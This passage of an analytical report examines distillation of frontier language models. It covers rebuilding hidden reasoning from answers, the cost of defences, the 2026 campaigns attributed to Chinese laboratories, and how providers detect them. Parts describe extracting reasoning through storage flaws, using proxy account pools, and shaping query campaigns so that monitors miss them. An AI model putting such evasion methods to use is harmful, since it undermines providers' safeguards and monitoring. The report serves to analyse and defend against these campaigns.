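*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) rewrote the reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. The training data came from 5,000 turns of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 working as a programming agent. The answers were the same in both training sets, and only the reasoning differed. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, the student scored 68.3 percent after training on the rewritten reasoning and 64.6 percent after training on the reasoning recorded in the original data. On MBPP+, a similar test, the scores were 59.5 and 52.4 percent.

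These differences are less reliable than they look. Wang ran each version only once, and the HumanEval+ score of the student trained on the original reasoning fell from 66.5 to 33.5 percent and then rose to 64.6 during training. Anthropic normally returns only summaries of its recent models' reasoning, so the "original" reasoning may have been incomplete. Wang also offers rewritten traces through an API and so has an interest in the result.

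Researchers who reran trace inversion got different results. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from 70.9 to 75.4 percent on MATH-500. Shen and colleagues used it without summaries on a much smaller student, whose score went from 15.0 percent to between 13.4 and 17.0 percent. Wang's student scored 3.7 percent on HumanEval+ after training on traces that often restated the answer instead of deriving it. The students, problems and inputs all differed. Each paper also proposes a competing method, so the researchers may have tuned trace inversion less carefully than their own method.

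In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a general-purpose model instead of training an inversion model. They give it the question and the target's answer, ask it to write a first-person solution, and have another model remove stray commentary. They ran the full process on one MATH-500 problem, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the target, and trained no student. The run shows that the software works, but not that a student can learn from the traces.

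Shen and colleagues prompted three open models to write reasoning for another model's responses. With DeepSeek's responses, training on this reasoning raised their student's GSM8K score from 27 percent to between 34 and 46 percent, compared with 58 percent for their own method. Prompting alone can thus produce useful traces, at least for school arithmetic.

### Learning from what the provider still shows

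A distiller may not need to reconstruct the hidden reasoning if the summaries are detailed enough. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, summaries from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, raised a student to between 52 and 55 percent on GSM8K. A similar student reached 57 percent with full traces from the undefended DeepSeek teacher. For school arithmetic, the summaries contained nearly everything this student could use.

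This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose students got much worse after training on summaries from the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. The results probably differ because the problems and the students did. A summary of a short calculation can include every step, as in Anthropic's greatest-common-divisor example. On harder problems, GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were only about a quarter as long as its reasoning, and the one in the vector example names steps without carrying them out. A student that imitates such summaries may learn to do the same. Zhang and colleagues' students also followed instructions well before training, so their performance had further to fall. Allouah and colleagues' student started near zero, and part of its gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

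A distiller can also ask for more explanation. Yu and colleagues asked the teacher for a brief solution, then sent a separate query about each step, requesting the full derivation and a check for missing cases. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, their Qwen student reached 79.3 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.3 percent after training on explanations the teacher wrote in one go. The method scored highest in 14 of 16 comparisons with three alternatives, including trace inversion.

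Asking the model to explain individual steps takes several calls per problem, so the provider can charge more and has more activity to notice. But a provider would find it hard to refuse such questions, because students and programmers ask them all the time. Even if Anthropic trains a model to decline requests for its internal reasoning, it can hardly stop the model from explaining why a step in a proof is valid.

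Finally, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning through flaws in how the three companies stored and returned it, and reported the flaws to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted the reuse of stored reasoning from their newer models. When Wang and colleagues tried three published extraction methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5 through one common interface, none recovered any reasoning. They tried only one or two questions per method, and other interfaces or models may still be vulnerable.

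### What hiding still achieves

These methods weaken the case for withholding reasoning, but withholding it still helps because a distiller who trains on the visible answers alone usually gets a worse student. When Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the target, adding rebuilt traces to its final responses raised their student's accuracy by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH-500.

To rebuild traces, the distiller also has to collect a surrogate's traces, train an inversion model and generate perhaps 5,000 tokens per problem, or about 50 million tokens for 10,000 problems. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford this, so the extra cost would mainly deter small distillers.

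The method depends on how much the answer reveals about the reasoning. Few sensible calculations give 999,000 miles as the answer to the problem about Jack's driving, and the inversion model can easily find one. But if a model reads a contract and answers only that a clause is unenforceable, dozens of arguments would fit, many of them wrong. The inversion model would have to supply the legal reasoning itself, and the answer would not show whether that reasoning was correct. Hiding the trace should protect more in such cases. Researchers have tested rebuilt traces mainly on mathematics, science and programming, where answers are easier to check.

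Programming is at the other extreme, as Jiang's results suggested. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on rebuilt traces for most subjects but on bare answers for programming problems. It scored 51.2 percent on HumanEval+, up from 20.7 percent when it was trained on rebuilt traces for every subject. The extra reasoning had been hurting its performance on short programming tasks.

Inversion may also work less well on hard problems. An inversion model given the final line of a proof that no open model could find may write something that sounds like a proof but skips the essential idea. None of the experiments used a target far ahead of every open model, so they don't show how much of a frontier model's advantage a distiller could recover this way.

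Trace inversion also affects defenses that alter the visible reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that a distiller can discard the altered trace and rebuild one from the answer, provided the answer is correct. The defense would then make the text worse for customers without stopping the distiller. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this on text defended by antidistillation sampling or any similar method. Their results without summaries suggest that the distiller would need a strong surrogate model.

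### Long agent tasks

The largest gap in the evidence concerns agents, models that use tools to do long tasks. As in the taxi example, a provider can't hide an agent's actions, because the customer's software carries them out. The record of a software repair shows which files the agent read, which tests it ran, what failed and what it changed next.

It is unclear whether a student could learn enough from such a record. The record doesn't show why the agent rejected a plausible fix, and a student that copies only the actions might do badly when a new task calls for a different choice. But error messages and test results often make the reason obvious, and an inversion model could infer many of the other reasons.

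Researchers could test whether a student needs the hidden reasoning by training three students on the same agent records: one on the actions alone, one on the actions and the real reasoning, and one on the actions and rebuilt reasoning. They would then have to test all three on tasks that take a skilled person hours. *TraceForge* comes closest to this experiment because its training data came from a programming agent, but Wang tested the students only on short functions and multiple-choice questions.

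## How much a distiller gains and what a delay is worth

Many of the defenses described so far make distillation more expensive without stopping it. Their value to a provider depends on how much a rival gains from the teacher's outputs and what the rival would have to pay to get the same ability another way.

### From copied style to copied skill

Early experiments suggested that distillers gained little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT responses that users had shared online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

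Tests with checkable answers gave a very different result. More imitation data did not improve the copies' performance on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The copies had learned to sound like ChatGPT. In one example about machine-learning algorithms, the best copy gave the same kind of overview, numbered list and summary as ChatGPT, but the content was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

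Two other findings have held up well. Training on about 6,000 examples written to resemble Natural Questions greatly improved the score on that test, so a narrow skill was much easier to copy than broad knowledge. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

Both findings help explain why reasoning traces later worked so well. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with traces from a Google Gemini model. Before training, the student solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. The traces probably taught the student to make better use of what it knew, since a thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics and it could already solve 84 percent of MATH-500.

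*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a larger test, in which DeepSeek used its own reasoning model as the teacher and trained students on about 800,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6 percent on the same competition, while the same base model scored 47.0 percent after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. DeepSeek could select from the teacher's full traces, so a rival with only summaries should expect a smaller gain.

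A test by Anthropic extends this evidence to programming agents. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. With summarized traces, the student scored 71.8 percent, so the full traces added 8.6 points over the summaries. Without the student's score before training, the total gain from distillation is unknown.

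### Teachers that grade and clean data

Distillers now also use teacher models for purposes other than imitating their answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Z.AI (Zhipu) had Claude judge model outputs, filter training data and write tasks with solutions. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.AI, and found that most of them served to clean outputs the company had already collected. Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' working environments from records of programming sessions and to judge the quality of answers.

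Altering a teacher's wording does little to stop a distiller from training a student on the teacher's grades. A grade may be a single number, and the student never has to imitate the text around it. To make the grade less useful, the provider would have to make it less accurate, which would also harm honest customers who use the model to check their work.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Nathan Lambert doubts that grading adds much, arguing that model-based grades are messy to use in reinforcement learning and that the strongest teachers cost too much for the job. He thinks distillation helps most earlier, when a developer fine-tunes a model on perhaps a million prompts with good responses, and especially when the developer is entering a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead.

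### The dispute over Chinese laboratories

American agencies wrote in a September 2026 advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article also notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

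Sokhansanj used Anthropic's first figures to question the importance of distillation. In February, Anthropic had attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers. If distillation explained most of a laboratory's success, one would expect MiniMax to be well ahead of DeepSeek.

Later figures weaken this argument. Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026. But DeepSeek was already a leading laboratory by then, so the new total doesn't show that distillation made it one. Sokhansanj's main point, that nobody has measured how much distillation contributed, still holds.

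In Interconnects in February, Lambert roughly estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together harvested 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His institute's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens in the comparable stage of training. He concluded that the harvested data could meaningfully improve a model, but doubted that it was crucial.

One reason is that outputs from a strong teacher are hard to use well. Researchers have often seen a particular teacher unexpectedly make a student worse, and Lambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. Another reason is that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and it requires the student to generate its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes synthetic data from frontier models as a very good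 way to start training a model to reason, but predicts that losing access wouldn't massively hamper Chinese laboratories.

Lambert also questions the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. He thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much effect. Moonshot's training records could settle this, but outsiders don't have them.

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its September account includes no scores from those experiments. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, as does Lambert, who builds open models partly by distillation.

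The campaigns suggest that the laboratories expect to benefit, since a laboratory wouldn't maintain thousands of fraudulent accounts for data it considered worthless. But this shows only that it values the data at more than it pays, which may be little compared with its other expenses.

### What the gap between models can show

The best downloadable models are now close behind the best commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

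A laboratory can catch up by hiring good researchers, obtaining more chips or reading what its competitors publish, so the narrow gap that some people treat as evidence that distillation works may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists replicating other companies' innovations as one way for laboratories with less computing power to keep pace. Measurements of the gap are also imperfect. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are.

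The history of the gap doesn't identify a cause either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington policy organization SCSP, compares the leading American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies say that distillation campaigns were under way throughout 2025. The lead might have grown more without them, or they might have made little difference. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation.

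Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models, three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. That three-month gap doesn't measure the value of distillation, because the two companies also differ in staff, computing budget and how much they care about open models.

American developers can also learn from closed models indirectly. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's influence could have reached Inkling.

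A convincing test would train one base model twice, with and without the teacher's data, then put both versions through the same reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues did this with a half-billion-parameter student and found that the distilled version stayed ahead. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model near the frontier.

### The price of ten million exchanges

Suppose a laboratory wants ten million exchanges. Assume that each uses 10,000 tokens, the low end of Lambert's range, and that the provider charges an average of $20 per million tokens. The bill is

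$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times \frac{\$20}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$2\text{ million}$$

If a defense forces the laboratory to send every prompt twice, the bill rises to $4 million. Doubling is a reasonable estimate for defenses that alter the text, since two calls per problem undid most of the effect of antidistillation sampling at its weaker settings. Smaller models and shorter problems cost much less. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 mini's answers, ten million answers would cost about $173,000.

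The laboratory could instead generate solutions with its own model and keep the correct ones. Assume this costs $1 per million tokens, or 1 cent per attempt, and that a program can check the results. If the model succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, it needs an average of 1/*s* attempts per correct solution. The teacher charges 20 cents, so the two options cost the same when

$$\frac{\$0.01}{s} = \$0.20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 5\%$$

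Doubling the teacher's price moves this point to 2.5 percent, so the defense changes the laboratory's decision only on problems that its own model solves between 2.5 and 5 percent of the time. Above 5 percent, the laboratory never needed the teacher, and below 2.5 percent, the teacher is still cheaper.

This calculation assumes that the teacher succeeds on its first try and that the laboratory has spare computing capacity. Lambert notes that companies with money but too few chips can get more computing power through API access. If the laboratory values its own computing at $4 per million tokens, it will prefer the teacher on any problem its own model solves less than 20 percent of the time, or less than 10 percent after the teacher's price doubles.

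The laboratory may have to hire experts when its own model almost never succeeds. If they charge $100 for each worked solution, 200,000 solutions cost $20 million. Assuming these would teach the student as much as the ten million exchanges, the laboratory would still choose the teacher at $4 million. The two options would cost the same only if the defense raised the original bill tenfold.

More generally, let *C* be the current cost of distillation, *A* the cost of the cheapest alternative that gives the same improvement, and *V* the value of that improvement to the distiller. Doubling the cost stops a distiller who would otherwise have gone ahead only if

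$$C < \min(A, V) < 2C$$

Anthropic's reported reduction in harvested data could raise the laboratory's bill to between $20 million and $200 million, which would matter much more than a doubling. But Anthropic achieved that reduction mainly by protecting reasoning and blocking attempts to extract it, so we can infer little from it about how much a provider can gain by rewording its answers.

A distiller's easiest alternative to a protected model may be another company's model. Anthropic reports that Z.AI tried to distill cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company, which Z.AI employees had judged to have weaker safeguards. If a provider protects only its newest model, or acts alone, a distiller may therefore lose no more than the difference between the best teacher and the next best.

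### A hobbyist and a large laboratory

The same percentage increase affects small and large distillers very differently. In the table below, the hobbyist wants 10,000 exchanges and the laboratory wants ten million, at the same price as before. Each must also spend an assumed $50,000 on skilled work to figure out how to clean the altered text.

| | Hobbyist | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill | $2,000 | $2 million |
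| Bill after doubling | $4,000 | $4 million |
| Cleaning work per exchange | $5 | half a cent |
| Likely alternative | Free public traces | Expert solutions for $20 million |

The hobbyist would probably give up, at least until someone published a cleaning script. Free data would often work just as well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning dataset with 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. For a laboratory that spends $500 million a year on development, doubling the bill raises total spending by 0.4 percent.

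A defense that only doubles the cost of distillation mostly deters people who pose little threat to the provider. A small company might also give up, especially if it wants a narrow skill that it can already distill from an open model.

Large distillers may not pay the listed price. Anthropic says the proxy services used by Chinese laboratories rely partly on stolen credit cards and API keys. It also found that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, shown them the responses and saved some of the exchanges for training. Any of those customers who paid Moonshot were covering part of the cost of the training data.

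### What some months are worth

A defense that can't deter a laboratory may still delay it. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the laboratory can make up the lost performance. Suppose a student loses 8.6 points because it gets only summaries, as in Anthropic's programming test. A laboratory that can gain 2 points a month by other means needs a little over four months to recover, while one that can gain 5 points a month needs less than two.

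To a provider, a delay is worth the extra sales it makes while rivals lack a comparable model. For example, a provider might have sales of $1 billion a month, 10 percent of which depend on staying ahead. Each extra month of lead is then worth about $100 million in sales. If the defense makes answers slightly worse and drives away 2 percent of sales, it costs $20 million a month. If the provider releases a new model every six months, the defense costs $120 million per model and has to delay rivals by at least 1.2 months each time to pay for itself. If it drives away only half a percent of sales, a delay of nine days is enough.

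A provider that turns distillers away also loses their payments. 许 reports that Anthropic had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the price assumed above, each trillion would be worth $20 million. But a provider also has to consider what investors think of its lead. As Anthropic prepared to go public, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how defensible such a lead is against Chinese competitors.

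The safety value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. While a capability exists only in models with safeguards, software companies can use those models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an unguarded copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents distillation as a safety issue and stresses that protecting exact reasoning traces is important for cybersecurity.

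The value of an extra month of delay varies. If most organizations need four months to install repairs, extending the delay from three months to five lets them finish before an equally capable open model appears. Extending it from six to eight adds much less. A delay also does little good if the organizations most at risk can't use the guarded model, or if another open model already has the same capability.

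Kevin Xu thinks a delay could backfire in the long run. He argues, as reported in Interconnects, that laboratories which rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Cutting them off would give American companies a short-term advantage but might force their rivals to become stronger. In Interconnected, Xu writes that he expects the independent Chinese laboratories to suffer most, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own.

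Lambert is less sure that a distiller has to stay behind its teacher. He points out in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. A Chinese laboratory would find it harder to surpass a rival's model this way, since it has no access to the internal versions that Anthropic could use. But if it can be done at all, American companies can't count on distillation to keep their rivals dependent on them.

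## Whether a provider can tell a distiller from a customer

A provider can ban a distiller or send it worse answers only after distinguishing it from honest customers. In 2026, American companies and government agencies described many distillation campaigns they had detected. Their accounts show that providers can find large campaigns, but they don't show how many careful ones providers missed.

### What detection looks for

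A provider can seldom identify a distiller from a single request. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen repeatedly, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any company might send such a prompt, so it looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

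Volume is the simplest sign. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

Coordination between accounts is another sign. In the first campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

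Anthropic has also built classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to catch requests for reasoning. DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and to write it out step by step. Honest customers make such requests too, so a single request is weak evidence of distillation.

### An early detector

Juuti and colleagues proposed one of the first automated detectors in *PRADA* (2018), when the models at risk were image classifiers. For each new picture an account sends, PRADA records the distance to the most similar earlier picture in the same category. It assumes that these distances roughly follow a bell curve for an honest customer. Many extraction attacks of the time made new pictures by altering old ones in regular steps, which distorted the curve. PRADA scores how well an account's distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm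 if the score falls below a threshold.

In one test on a classifier of road signs, an attacker who needed 6,680 queries would have had to send another 41,160 useless ones to avoid PRADA's alarm, for a total about seven times as large. But PRADA recognized one way of making queries, and later attacks used others. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 artificial pictures, and *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable against attacks that send a ready-made collection of unrelated pictures.

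### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on February 23. It attributed 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which reached Claude through proxy services that resell access from large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

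Google and OpenAI made their own reports that month. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) says that Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Just Security reports that OpenAI complained to the House Select Committee on China about DeepSeek.

In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators that Alibaba had illicitly extracted capabilities from Claude, in the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

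The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on September 8. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Two days later, Anthropic described campaigns by seven laboratories. Its list leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's minimum figures for exchanges with Claude.

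| Laboratory | February report | September report | Period in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |
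| SenseTime | not named | no figure | |

The figures cover periods too different to support a ranking, but they show that distillers behave very differently. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. It also added the same prompt to every request. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A volume limit that stopped Alibaba's accounts would have missed Moonshot's.

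### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it identified the first three laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It matched some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. Anyone can look up the profiles and plans, but only Anthropic has the request logs, which would be hard to publish without exposing customers' conversations.

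Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. In the June letter, Anthropic cited 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure of 151 million covers May to July. The periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The traffic may have grown sharply in July, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June.

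The advisory contains at least one clear error. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the advisory a poor source for details.

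The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment in June. It also quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic itself named three months later. Tian attributed the allegations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and called distillation a widely adopted technique.

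Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China rejected the American claims and warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

### One distiller among 10,000 accounts

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one in 10,000 belongs to a distiller, which makes 100 distilling accounts and 999,900 honest ones. The detector catches every distiller and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest accounts, or 9,999 of them. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is then

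$$\frac{100}{100 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

If the provider bans every flagged account, it cuts off about 100 honest customers for each distilling account. For half of the flagged accounts to be distillers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. Repeated testing makes matters worse. If the provider checks every account weekly and the errors are independent, an honest customer's chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

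$$1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 41\%$$

Sending flagged accounts worse answers, as the agencies recommend, would affect the same 9,999 customers. Unlike a banned customer, who knows about the ban and can appeal, a customer who gets subtly altered answers may never find out. According to the advisory, Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a distiller may be more likely to notice the change than an honest customer.

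Providers can do better by combining signs. A second check with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would reduce the 9,999 wrongly flagged accounts to about 100, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the mistakes would often be related, because a customer who sends large batches of similar prompts for an honest reason may fail both checks.

The provider could also examine only the busiest 10,000 accounts. If all 100 distilling accounts were among them, a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag just 99 honest customers. This approach would work against a campaign like Alibaba's but would miss accounts that send six requests a day.

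False alarms do less harm if the first response is milder than a ban. Anthropic can require the holder of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and ban the account only if they fail. An honest customer loses some time and privacy but keeps the service. However, as Uren's description of the gray market showed, distillers can get other people to pass these checks for them.

### Looking for groups of accounts

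Providers can also look for suspicious groups of accounts. Khilar tested how well this works when a distiller has hidden every payment, device and network link between its accounts, leaving the provider with only the prompts to analyze.

The test used real conversations between the public and ChatGPT. Khilar replaced 50 of each week's accounts with colluding ones, which together sent about 1,640 prompts. Each sent about as many as a typical user, so none stood out by volume. The most robust of Khilar's monitors works in four steps:

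1. It converts each account's prompts into a numerical summary of their topics.
2. It compares this summary with the traffic of the previous four weeks.
3. It finds the group of accounts whose topics depart from normal in the most similar way, and gives the group a score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in about 99 percent of past periods.

Khilar then finalized the design and ran the monitor once on 17 weeks of conversations that had not been used to develop it. In the main test, the monitor detected a campaign of generated mathematics problems in every week and raised a false alarm in about 2 percent of the periods without a campaign. When half of the campaign's prompts were ordinary, it detected the campaign 57 percent of the time. In earlier tests, monitors that analyzed each account separately had detected almost nothing.

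The monitor detects when several accounts change topic together, which can happen without any copying. When Khilar simulated honest customers running the GSM8K test questions from ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm every time. A company comparing several models before buying one could produce the same pattern.

More generally, Khilar argues that a provider can see a campaign only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users that week. Suppose a group of honest users that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction *π* of weeks. Any test must react to both groups in the same way, so it raises false alarms in at least *π* times the fraction of campaigns it catches. If the provider tolerates a false-alarm rate of *α*, then

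$$\text{fraction of campaigns caught} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such a group appears in one week in five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, the provider can catch at most 5 percent of these campaigns.

Khilar's conditions were also much easier than those a real provider faces. Colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of each test. At 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near 1 percent. One account in 10,000 is 250 times rarer than 2.5 percent. A distiller who can distort the monitor's record of normal traffic can weaken the monitor further.

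Evading detection reduced how much the student gained. A student with 360 million parameters gained 10.4 points on GSM8K from 3,000 queries in a campaign that the monitor could detect, but 4.4 points, or 42 percent as much, from the best campaign that evaded every monitor. The distiller had trouble finding prompts that were both useful and typical of real users. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small student, and 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400.

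A company that forwards its own customers' requests doesn't have that problem, because its prompts come from real users. If the forwarded traffic matches ordinary traffic exactly, no monitor that sees only prompts can distinguish the two. The match may be imperfect, for example if one account carries fragments of many people's conversations. Khilar didn't simulate such a campaign.

A provider can also run an experiment on a suspicious group of accounts. Khilar proposes slowing the accounts down at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work, but it also flagged 82 to 98 percent of honest teams that had backup accounts. A full test takes about three months.

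### When chosen queries look random

For some simple kinds of model, theorists have shown that no efficient monitor can reliably stop extraction by watching queries alone. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) considers a learner trying to copy a function while an eavesdropper sees every query and answer. The learner aims to get a good copy without revealing anything to the eavesdropper beyond what random examples would reveal. This is worth doing only if the function can be learned from chosen queries but not from random examples.

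Parity functions have this property. Such a function contains a secret list of bits, *s*. Given a query *a*, also a list of bits, it counts the positions where both lists have a 1 and returns 1 if the count is odd:

$$f(a) = a_1s_1 + a_2s_2 + \dots + a_ns_n \pmod 2$$

Suppose *s* is 1011. The query 1100 shares a 1 with *s* in one position, so the answer is 1. The query 1110 shares a 1 with *s* in two positions, so the answer is 0. Changing the third bit of the query changed the answer, so the third bit of *s* is 1. The learner can find the other bits the same way.

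The function may also sometimes give a wrong answer. *Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Ozer and Yun, 2026), shows that the learner can overcome this noise by repeating each comparison with different starting queries. This takes a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the length of *s*. With random queries, the noise makes the problem far harder, and the best known method takes nearly exponential time.

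A monitor could easily spot pairs of queries that differ in a single bit. Canetti and Karchmer's learner therefore adds a mask to each query. The mask looks random to everyone else, but the learner knows how it was made and can remove its effect from the answers. To tell the masked queries from random ones, the monitor would have to solve a problem called learning parity with noise. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can solve it, although nobody has proved this. Under a stronger version of the assumption, the method also works for moderate-size decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests on the input.

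Karchmer used this to derive a limit on defenses in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). A defense is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops anyone from copying it. Under the same stronger assumption, no efficient defense that only analyzes queries can be sound for every such decision tree while meeting even a basic form of completeness. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) draws the same conclusion about model stealing and leaves open what attackers could do without such assumptions.

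The setting of these theorems is very different from that of language models. The disguised queries look like random strings of bits, which would stand out among questions about tax forms and software bugs. The proofs also cover only certain simple functions. Ozer and Yun point out that some deeper neural networks can contain pseudorandom functions, which nobody can copy efficiently with any queries. A real provider also sees payments, addresses and timing, as well as queries.

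Language-model distillers also need such a disguise less. Covert learning is for functions that can't be learned from random examples, whereas a student model can learn a great deal from a teacher's answers to ordinary questions. A distiller can therefore send the teacher questions collected from real people, without using cryptography.

### Transcripts bought from someone else

A distiller that buys transcripts does not have to query the provider. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. Applications and routing services between users and Claude had logged and sold the conversations. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations for training.

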